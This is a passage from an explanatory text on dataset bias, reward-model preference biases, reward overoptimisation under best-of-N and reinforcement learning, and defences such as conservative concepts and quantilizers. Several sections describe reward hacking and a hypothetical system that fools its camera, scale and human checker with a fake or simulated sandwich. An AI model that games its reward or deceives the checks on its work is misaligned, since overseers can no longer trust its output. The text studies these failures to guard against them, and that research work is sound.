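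Reweighting has a cost, because half the total weight now rests on 50 photographs. If someone mislabels one sunny tank, it does as much damage as 19 mislabelled cloudy ones. The effective sample size measures the loss:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (950 × 0.526² + 50 × 10²) ≈ 190.

The weighted sample is roughly as informative as 190 photographs taken at random where the system will be used. Reweighting reduced the bias but increased the effect of chance. *Photo-z Estimation* (2016) describes this problem with galaxies. The labelled galaxies differed so much from the unlabelled ones that including all of them gave a very small effective sample size and poor estimates. The paper therefore used a new sample of 15,000 galaxies that excluded those with a weight of zero.

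More photographs from the same people would not help anyone who ignores the weights. Increasing the sample from 1,000 photographs to 100,000 reduces the margin of error on the 95% score from about 1.4 percentage points to about 0.14, but the estimate is still 45 points too high. The larger sample is useful to someone who knows the weights, because it contains about 5,000 of the rare photographs and has an effective size of about 19,000.

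This advantage disappears as the correlation approaches 100%. If 99.9% of tank photographs are cloudy and 99.9% of empty-forest photographs are sunny, a sample of 10,000 includes only about ten exceptions, and the effective sample size is about 40. At 100%, the sample contains no sunny tanks, so their weight would be 0.25/0, and there is no photograph to apply it to. Importance weighting therefore works only if every kind of case that will occur in use has some chance of being sampled.

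A developer can work out the weights without knowing which feature differs, in this case the weather, if unlabelled photographs from the place of use are available. The developer trains a classifier to tell those photographs from the ones in the sample, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a probability *c* that a photograph comes from the place of use, the weight is *c*/(1 − *c*). For a sunny tank, the correct value of *c* is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.025), or about 0.91, which again gives a weight of 10. The method doesn't help with cases that do not exist yet.

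### Telling data sets apart

A classifier can tell two samples apart only if they differ. In 2011, Torralba and Efros used this to check image collections for bias, in a game they called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added images.

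Some of this was unsurprising, because the collections had different purposes. But when the researchers cropped the images from five collections to show only cars, a classifier still identified which collection a car came from 61% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

These differences affected what a recogniser learned about cars. The researchers scored recognisers by average precision, which is high when a recogniser ranks pictures with cars above pictures without them. The mean score was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same collection and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The size of the drop is hard to interpret, because some collections were much easier than others. Recognisers trained to detect people using ImageNet, a large collection of internet images, even scored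 higher on average on other collections than on ImageNet itself.

Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game of identifying which collection an image came from, using three collections that each contained between 12 million and a billion images from the internet. A network trained on a million images from each collection identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged 45.4% on the same task, with unlimited time and free access to the training images.

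Liu and He tested whether the network was relying on technical traces, such as how each collection compressed its files. They blurred the images, added noise or shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and accuracy never fell below 68%. They also split a single collection at random into three parts and trained a network to tell the parts apart. It could memorise a small training set but did no better than chance on new images, so the network needed real differences between the collections to succeed.

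A network could learn most of the differences between image collections while training for another purpose. In one test, a network learned to fill in missing parts of images, with no information about which collection each image came from. A simple classifier using that network's features then identified the source collection with 78.4% accuracy.

The collections differ, so at most one of them can match the visual world, but this evidence does not show which differences would mislead a system that has to recognise tanks. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) traces several of these differences to how people built the collections. One collection comes entirely from the photo-sharing site Flickr and contains many outdoor scenes and pictures of people together. Another had the fewest different objects per image, possibly because its makers kept images that resembled those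 in ImageNet, which tend to show one object. If so, this filter would have carried a bias from ImageNet into the new collection.

Text datasets have similar traces. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, studied datasets used to train language models. All came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and their makers had cleaned them in similar ways. A small classifier could still identify which of three datasets a passage came from with 74.8% accuracy. When it had to distinguish only C4 from FineWeb, its accuracy was 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

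No single feature explained the result. Removing line breaks, lists and other formatting lowered accuracy on the two collections from 87% to 72%, and a classifier given only word frequencies still reached 63%. When a language model rewrote every passage sentence by sentence, accuracy fell only to 83%. Many differences between samples can therefore remain after one visible difference is corrected.

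Mansour and Heckel also tested whether the traces carry over to models. They took three language models, each trained on a different collection, and had each generate text from a single token (a word or part of one). Their classifier, trained only on the original collections, matched the generated text to the right collection 89.15% of the time, compared with 89.76% for the original passages. Almost everything the classifier used to recognise a collection had passed into the model's output. The models were trained to predict their collection's text, so reproducing its formatting and vocabulary was part of doing the task well, even though they were not instructed to imitate these features.

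A bias in who gets written about can carry over in the same way into a model's predictions about the world. McMilin gave language models sentences such as "In 1953, [blank] was a teenager" and measured the probability of "he" and "she". Boys and girls were about equally common in every year, so the date should make no difference. McMilin expected women to appear less often in texts about earlier times and about places with less equality, and found that pronouns correlated with dates and places in models from BERT, released in 2018, to GPT-4 Turbo. Larger models were not much less affected than smaller ones. "He" may well be the more accurate prediction of how a sentence on the web continues, even though it is no more accurate about teenagers in 1953.

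### A cure that depended on answer length

A spurious feature can also mislead the researchers who study a model. Rao and colleagues studied how easily a model recovers from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow examples causes bad behaviour to spread more widely. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one, using the risky answers first, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. Along the way, they tested the model on the usual eight questions, 50 times each.

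Misaligned answers dropped sharply after training on only 40 safe examples, and they remained rare when the researchers resumed training on risky ones. At first, it seemed that a little good training might protect a model against later bad training.

But the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with new safe answers of about the same length as the risky ones. The rapid recovery and the protection both largely disappeared, and risky examples could misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice.

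Length was correlated with safety in this sample, just as cloudy weather was correlated with tanks in the story. Without the second experiment, the researchers could have attributed the effect to the safe content when it depended on length. They do not explain how length produced the effect, and they tested only one model, so it is unclear whether other "realignment" results have the same flaw. Matching the lengths was a good test because it changed the suspected feature while keeping the meaning the same. The researchers could run this test only because someone had noticed the difference in length.

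### What preference data reward

Accidental patterns in people's choices can also affect the reward models used to train chat assistants. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these models favour five features that do not in themselves make an answer better: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

To isolate a single feature, such as length, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing ordinary long and short answers would not isolate length, because long answers often contain more information. Both versions in each pair were rewrites, so side effects of rewriting should not favour either. For each feature, the researchers made 100 pairs, asked three people to judge each pair, and took the majority view. They compared these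 judgements with those of four reward models and of three general models acting as judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed with people more than half the time and chose the exaggerated version far more often than people did. The general models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

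With lists, by contrast, the reward models chose the answer containing a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much, so the two agreed fairly well. A strong preference for lists is a bias only if the developers want something other than what these people chose.

To find where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had list formatting, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The reward models had apparently turned small imbalances in the sample into strong preferences. That is a reasonable explanation for lists, but 54.4% is a very slight imbalance to explain the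 results for jargon. The language models used to build the reward models may also have contributed, and the study did not separate the two causes.

To correct this, the researchers added the missing kind of case. They found pairs in which neither answer had the feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and trained the model to keep preferring the other answer. The model learned, for example, not to favor a bad answer because it contains jargon. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length.

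The correction increased disagreement for the other two features, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had been choosing lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so they did not need training against either feature. Every added example also showed the feature in the losing answer, which could teach a model that the feature is bad in itself. The method therefore works best when developers already know which way the model errs.

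It also requires them to think of the feature in advance. Movva and colleagues developed a method that avoids this requirement. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract one answer's list from the other's, and use a sparse autoencoder to break the difference into 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers calculate how much each feature raises or lowers an answer's chance of winning for a given difference in length.

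They applied this to seven data sets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The features predicted people's choices better than chance, achieving about 67% of a full reward model's improvement. Some labellers had also written down their reasons, which the method had never seen. In 60.4% of cases, at least one of the features found in a pair fitted the written reason, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those that did not apply.

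The data sets often reward opposite things:

| Data set | Feature of an answer | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by visitors to a public website | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF, an early set for training assistants | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| PRISM, conversations about values | Will not give a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 points |
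| Reddit, votes on forum replies | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |
| Community Alignment, choices by people in five countries | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

About three-quarters of the labellers behind the last result placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so a dislike of environmentalism probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked, which means the labellers were rejecting a digression. A reward model could learn from the same choices that sustainability is bad, and apply that to questions where it is relevant. The labels are right about every pair in the sample, but the sample lacks pairs in which mentioning sustainability would have helped.

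The result for refusals is harder to classify. In the pairs where the feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a harmful request and the other often complied, and visitors to LMArena usually voted against the refusal. A small reward model trained on these votes picked the right answer on a safety test 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest raised the score to 46.2% without significantly changing scores on other abilities, such as mathematics.

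This correction is effective and takes little work, but it differs from correcting the tank photographs, where the labels were accurate and some cases were missing. Here the researchers overruled people who had probably voted for what they wanted. The votes are a fair sample of the concept "answers that visitors to this website like" but a misleading one of "answers a safe assistant should give". Nobody can tell from the data alone which of these the developers have in mind.

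The choice also affects model rankings, because LMArena uses the same votes to compare models. With the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points on LMArena's scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Choices that nobody was offered

A preference that people hold can be missing from the data because no pair of answers let them express it. For example, after a bereavement, some people would want a chatbot's reply to speak to their faith, and others would want a secular reply. If every answer offered is secular, people's choices will show which secular answer they like best but nothing about faith. Importance weighting can't correct this, because pairs that include a religious answer had no chance of being sampled.

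Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked one of four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. One answer was a language model's default, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

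The values came from two scales used in international surveys. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to self-expression. People in every country were spread widely along both scales. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, all the models' answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive end, in a region that covered only 41% of people's scores.

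Making a model's output more random did not solve the problem, because it mostly varied the wording of the answers rather than their values. Developers usually collect alternatives by drawing several answers independently from one or more models. In sets of four answers drawn this way, on average only 15% of sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values.

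The models could produce the missing answers if asked. When the researchers told a model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values", the figures rose to 60% and 53%. They call this method negatively correlated sampling because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

One experiment tested how much the answers offered to a labeller affect learning. GPT-4o labelled answers to prompts from PRISM, always preferring the same one of the four values. Llama models were then trained on its choices and compared with the original models to see whether their answers had moved towards that value. When the answers offered to GPT-4o were drawn independently, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when those answers came from 21 different models. When GPT-4o chose among varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned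 models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

The same program labelled the training data and judged the results, so any errors in how it identified "traditional" answers affected both. But this was true for every version of the data, and the versions differed only in the set of answers the program chose from, which is good evidence that this set caused the difference in results. The two scales also capture some of the most prominent differences in values worldwide, so subtler preferences may be even harder to learn from independently drawn answers.

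Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the new method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Movva and colleagues compared this dataset with PRISM, whose labellers had received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers in a pair tended to differ in style, or in whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended something luxurious or cheap. Developers can run this check before paying anyone to choose between answers, because it uses only the answers.

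But asking for "diverse values" leaves the model to decide which values count as diverse. The sustainability result may be an example of how this goes wrong, since a model that must produce four different sets of values may add a theme the user's question did not call for. Even if a pair differs in a way people care about, a model can then learn the wrong thing from it.

### Who did the choosing

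The number of comparisons in a data set can give a misleading impression of how many people it represents. Zhang, Milli and colleagues compare theirs with two earlier ones:

| Data set | Comparisons | People choosing | Comparisons not in English | People per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | 115 | 0% | 1 |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 | 1% | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 | 66% | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

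In HH-RLHF, 115 people made about 1,470 comparisons each on average. That is enough to learn their tastes quite precisely, but collecting more choices from them wouldn't show what anyone else prefers. Because only one person judged each prompt, a developer can't tell whether a surprising choice reflects a mistake, an unusual taste or a common view.

Community Alignment is much broader, and it includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. But they were all paid workers on a data-labelling platform, earning $28 to $90 an hour. Balancing a sample on three characteristics is a form of reweighting, and it corrects for other differences only to the extent that they correlate with those three. Someone who takes paid labelling work may be more comfortable with chatbots than a neighbour of the same age, gender and ethnicity.

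The contradictions between data sets may come from the people who made them, such as the visitors to LMArena who vote against refusals. But the data sets also differ in their prompts, instructions and available answers, and Movva and colleagues did not separate these causes. To separate them, a developer would need different groups of people to judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

Even when a group of labellers is well chosen, combining their choices can hide disagreement among them. In Community Alignment, answers in paragraphs usually lose to answers in lists, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the labellers prefer paragraphs. A reward model that learns one preference for everybody will score lists higher for those people too. The researchers also learned this preference separately for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations. This improved predictions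 of the person's other choices by only about 1%, but the gain came from a single feature that developers can safely leave to individual taste.

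## What changes when the learned category becomes a goal?

A spam filter sorts emails that other people wrote, and the farmer's app sorts photographs that the farmer took, so neither program affects which cases it receives. A system whose goal is a learned category searches for cases, or makes them, and keeps those that the classifier scores highly. It can therefore run into the classifier's mistakes far more often than a test on ordinary cases would suggest.

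Suppose a classifier never rejects a true member of the category and wrongly accepts one non-member in 10,000. On a test of 10,000 cases, half of them members, it would make half a mistake on average. Now suppose a program goes through 1,000,000 candidates, only one of which is a true member. The classifier accepts that one, along with about

999,999 × 1/10,000 ≈ 100

false ones. If the program picks one of the 101 at random, it has about a 1% chance of getting the true member. The classifier is as accurate as before, but members made up half of the test and make up only a millionth of the candidates.

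This calculation assumes that the search spreads evenly over the candidates, so that false acceptances turn up at the rate measured in the test, and that the program treats all accepted candidates alike. But most classifiers give a score, and a program looking for a member will usually take the candidate with the highest one. Its success then depends entirely on whether the true member outscores all 100 false ones, and we can't determine that from the error rate of one in 10,000. A stronger search may alter a candidate step by step to raise its score, instead of choosing from a fixed list. It can then reach kinds of case that were never in the test, where nobody has measured the error rate.

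### The top of the ranking

In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse which of the reward model's errors matter here. Let *u* be an answer's position in the reward model's ranking of everything the language model might write, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. The winner lies below position *u* only if all N answers do, which has probability *u*ᴺ. With 64 answers, the winner comes from the top 1% of the ranking with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁴, or about 47%. If *Q*(*u*) is the average true quality of answers at position *u*, the expected quality of the winner is

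*V*(N) = ∫₀¹ *Q*(*u*) N*u*ᴺ⁻¹ d*u*.

A reward model can therefore rank 99% of answers perfectly and still do harm at N = 64, if it ranks the top 1% badly. A test that averages over all answers would hardly reveal the problem. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares scorers that reverse the order of either the best answers or the worst ones. When a scorer reversed the best answers, results looked acceptable under weak optimisation but collapsed as optimisation grew stronger. A scorer that ranked the best answers correctly was good enough to guide training.

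### Food in the room

Taylor and colleagues give an example where the wrongly accepted cases are easy to picture. Developers want to train a system to put food in a room. They place various objects on a scale in front of a camera, and people label the readings from food as good and the rest as bad. The developers might also have someone in the room press a button whenever there is food.

When nobody is trying to make a fake, an object that looks like a sandwich, weighs as much as one and convinces a person is almost always a sandwich. A classifier trained on camera images, scale readings and human judgments of such objects would probably pass any ordinary test. But a capable system might be able to make a fake that passes all three checks. The training data do not distinguish this plan from putting real food in the room, so if the fake is easier, a system that searches for the best plan may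 choose it.

Better sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this approach will work with highly capable systems. They sketch an alternative in which the system rates states of the world instead of sensor readings. A function φ summarises each state *S* as a short list of numbers, and the developers identify one state *G* in which there is certainly a sandwich. The system then tries to maximise

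*U*(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖²,

which is highest when the summary of *S* matches that of *G*.

The proposal now depends on φ. If developers choose φ to help predict future observations, it should distinguish a sandwich from a rock on the scale and from a printed photograph in front of the camera, which moving the camera would expose. It might not distinguish a real sandwich from a simulation that the system feeds into its own sensors, because the simulation could match every later observation. Taylor and colleagues suggest requiring φ to change slowly. Just before the simulation starts, the system can still find out that the room contains no sandwich, so φ should be far from its value at *G* and could not reach that value in one step. They say this idea needs more work. They also note that a simulation would be a strange way to deliver a sandwich, and that the incentive to use one is greater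 when the real task is very difficult.

### The dispute over faces

Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile, in the sense that leaving out one component can ruin the result. Without boredom, for instance, the best possible future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. But programs that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suggests that a system trained on enough examples would make neither mistake.

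Critics of the analogy ask what happens if we search for the image that a face classifier scores highest. Programs that adjust an image to raise a classifier's score, such as Google's DeepDream, tend to produce nightmarish patterns. Defenders answer that face generators work differently. A typical generator turns random numbers into an image, and even its most probable input gives an ordinary face.

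Both observations are correct, but they concern different operations. Sampling produces an image from roughly the same distribution as the training photographs, so the result is usually typical. Maximising means searching for the highest score anywhere, including among images unlike any photograph, where training did little to make the score accurate. The generated faces are good evidence that a network can learn a complicated category without dropping an important part, but not that the learned score stays accurate when a program searches for its maximum.

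Training a language model against a reward model falls between the two. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. If training worked perfectly, the new probability of an answer *z* would be proportional to

π₀(*z*) × exp(*r*(*z*)/λ),

where π₀(*z*) is its original probability, *r*(*z*) is its score and λ is the strength of the penalty. A very large λ leaves the original sampling almost unchanged. As λ approaches zero, the model gives only the answer with the highest score.

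In an example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model gives one of three answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two have a probability of 49% each, and the third has a probability of 2%. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature. Suppose that feature is 1 for the third answer and 0 for the others, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64.

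| Penalty λ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, training mainly moves probability from the second answer to the first, and both the score and the quality rise. With a weaker penalty, it moves probability to the third answer, and the score keeps rising even though that answer is the worst of the three.

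Developers could avoid this by staying close to sampling, but they would give up much of the benefit, because people often want AI systems to do better than the examples, such as by writing an outstanding essay instead of a typical one. Grace doubts, however, that people will want systems that search as hard as possible. If such systems cause trouble whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers have a reason to prefer ones that carry out a role predictably, as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules. The face dispute is therefore partly about which kind of system developers will build.

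### Measurements of falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a learned score rises. Because human judgements were expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised language models against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

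They measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. For the best of *n* answers it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting value by α/β. Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and then tested it successfully up to *n* = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. In their setup, a KL penalty worked like stopping the training early: it did not improve the quality available at a given distance from the original model.

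Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit, and optimisation will eventually produce answers that are too long. Random noise in the score isn't enough to explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread, average quality still rises with the score, but only half as fast.

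A score can also be wrong without doing any harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible results of stronger selection: quality may improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Gui and colleagues show that, when errors are independent of quality, the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps improving as selection gets stronger. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve predicts, the highest scores eventually come from errors alone, and quality returns to the level of a random answer. It can drop below that level if the worst answers have the most variable scores.

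In 2026, several groups measured such declines directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used questions with known answers, so they did not need a second model to judge quality. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and picked the one that a reward model scored highest. On school maths problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when they sampled 512 answers. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

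Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. During training, a cheap model, GPT-4o mini, judged which criteria each answer met. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded Qwen's answers to a separate set of medical questions. The two scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then declined from a peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's score dropped by 21.5 percentage points.

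The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors might have changed as the answers changed. To reduce the decline, they ignored a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion always earned reward. With about half the criteria left out, the decline on science questions shrank to 16.4 points.

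The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the rise and fall remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Gui and colleagues found less uniform results. They tested 13 reward models on five public tasks, with 32 answers per question, and found inaccurate rankings at the top in only six of the 65 combinations. All six involved writing code. For three of those reward models, the highest-scoring program was 7.6 to 17.1 percentage points less likely to be correct than a random one. They also tested four reward models on the same kind of school maths problems Yu and colleagues used, with up to 256 answers each, and found no clear decline. The two groups used different language models and reward models, so both results can be right. A decline is a real risk, but developers have to check for it in each combination of task, language model and reward model.

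### Conservative concepts

One response to strange cases that score well is to teach the system a category that excludes them. Taylor and colleagues call this a conservative concept. They imagine showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then asking it to make a screwdriver. The simplest rule that fits may also accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which could be cheaper to produce. The narrowest rule accepts only the 10,000 original screwdrivers, so the system can't make a new one. The designers want a rule between these two.

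Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* illustrates this with numbers. Suppose 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple but accepts only nine numbers, and "primes between 3 and 19" accepts seven. A system that searches for the largest member could choose a number with a thousand digits under the first rule, but nothing above 19 under the other two.

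Unlike ordinary labelling, this approach does not require designers to foresee every danger. *Conservative concept* describes a system that must make a burrito that is safe to eat. Designers could label a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, but the system might still accept one containing ricin. If they labelled that too, it might accept one containing radioactive iodine. A system that instead stays close to the positive examples, none of which is poisonous, may avoid all three.

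Learning such a boundary is harder than describing it. One option is to accept only cases that every hypothesis in the version space accepts. In the tank example, tanks under cloudy skies are the only cases that all sixteen fitting concepts accept, so a conservative system would look only for those. It would make no false acceptances, but it would miss tanks in the sun, which are half of what the Army wanted.

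Yu and colleagues built a graded version for language models. They sampled ordinary answers to maths problems and trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on them. The network predicts well on answers like those and badly on unusual ones, so its error can serve as a measure of strangeness:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × (prediction error)².

Choosing the best of 512 answers by this score raised accuracy on school maths from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the hard reasoning tasks, for which the network had no training, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 11.0%. But ignoring the reward model and picking the least strange answer gave 22.1% on those tasks, which suggests that the reward model made the choices worse there. The penalty also lowers the score of a correct answer that reaches its result in an unusual way. This matters little in school maths, but it would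 matter more in research, where the most valuable answers may be unlike any in the sample.

Yu and colleagues also tested how much the measure of strangeness matters, by training the network to predict the activations of a random network instead. The figures are for accuracy on school maths with 512 answers:

| Weight on the penalty | Using the reward model's activations | Using a random network's activations |
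|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 (penalty only) | 79.8% | 72.9% |

As we would expect from the ugly duckling theorem, whether an answer was typical depended on the representation, and one representation was much more useful than the other. A poisoned burrito looks the same as a safe one in a photograph and differs only slightly in its chemistry, whereas a safe burrito in a green wrap stands out. *conservative concept* therefore recommends drawing the boundary around the causes of what the system observes, rather than around the images. The system must still represent poison and give it enough weight.

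Another approach limits the search without changing the category. Taylor and colleagues describe a "quantilizer", which ranks possible actions by their chance of success and picks at random from, for example, the top 1%. With that cutoff, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under ordinary sampling. If ordinary sampling would cause a disaster once in a billion choices, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in ten million. The same limit means that it seldom finds anything rare. In the search for one true member among a million candidates, the top 1% contains 10,000 candidates, so a quantilizer would pick the true member at most once in 10,000 tries. A softer version of best-of-N, which usually but not always picks a high-scoring candidate, had modest benefits for robot control in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models*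 (2026). No single degree of softness was best on both of the paper's measures for every type of error.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) questioned whether conservative concepts need separate work. Suppose some process can determine, given enough time, whether an object is a burrito, and the system earns reward when that process identifies its product as one. A system able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could earn high reward by making only those, without being told to be conservative. If no such process exists, and the designers merely hope that the system will extend the concept as they intended, Christiano thought the approach was unlikely to work. The first half of this argument is persuasive where mistakes do little harm and the checking process is reliable. In the food example, however, the system can fool the camera, the scale and the person that do the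 checking.

*Conservative concept* warns that a powerful search could also find loopholes in the definition of "conservative", since even a narrow category may include a few dangerous cases. The article suggests that a system could apply the same caution to its plans, for example by preferring to make a burrito from bought ingredients rather than with nanomachines. If every ordinary plan has serious drawbacks, the system could flag the unusual step and ask the user to check it before going ahead.

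## How can a system notice the ambiguity and ask about it?

Ordinary training gives a network one way of sorting cases without showing that other ways fit the examples equally well. Taylor and colleagues point out that neural networks are often very confident in their answers even when they shouldn't be, so the network in the tank story would probably label a photo of a tank on a sunny day "empty forest" with high confidence. To notice the ambiguity, a system has to hold at least two hypotheses that fit its examples and find a case on which they disagree. It can then ask a person about that case, and the answer eliminates one of the hypotheses.

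### Answering only when the hypotheses agree

In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) define a standard, KWIK, for learners that may answer "I don't know". The learner starts with a set of hypotheses and receives cases one at a time, in an order that an adversary may choose. For each case, it either gives an answer or says "I don't know", and if it says "I don't know", it receives the correct label. To meet the standard, all the answers it gives must be within ε of the correct ones, with probability at least 1 − δ. It must also keep the number of "I don't know"s below a fixed limit.

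If the set *H* of hypotheses is finite and the labels contain no errors, the learner can keep the version space and answer only when every hypothesis in it gives the same answer. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", gets the label and deletes the hypotheses that disagree with it. Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most |*H*| − 1 of them.

For the sixteen concepts that fit the tank photographs, this limit is 15, but four labels are enough, one for each missing kind of photograph. A learner that considers only "tank" and "cloudy" needs only one label. The limit is more useful when there are few hypotheses and many cases. In the paper's example, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One customer starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 customers there are about a million possible groups, but only 20 × 19 = 380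 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner has to answer "I don't know" at most 379 times.

Unlike the PAC guarantee, the KWIK guarantee does not require the cases in use to resemble those in training. This matters when a system's own choices affect which cases it meets. In an example from Li and colleagues, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a finish by one of three routes and must find the route with the lowest cost. The cost of each step is a weighted sum of three known features, but the weights are unknown. The agent tries the middle route, which costs 13. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit all its observations and would make each of the other routes cost 14. An agent that relied on this estimate would always take the middle route, even though the top route costs 12. A KWIK learner works out which step costs its observations determine, finds a step on the top route whose cost they don't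 determine, and tries that route.

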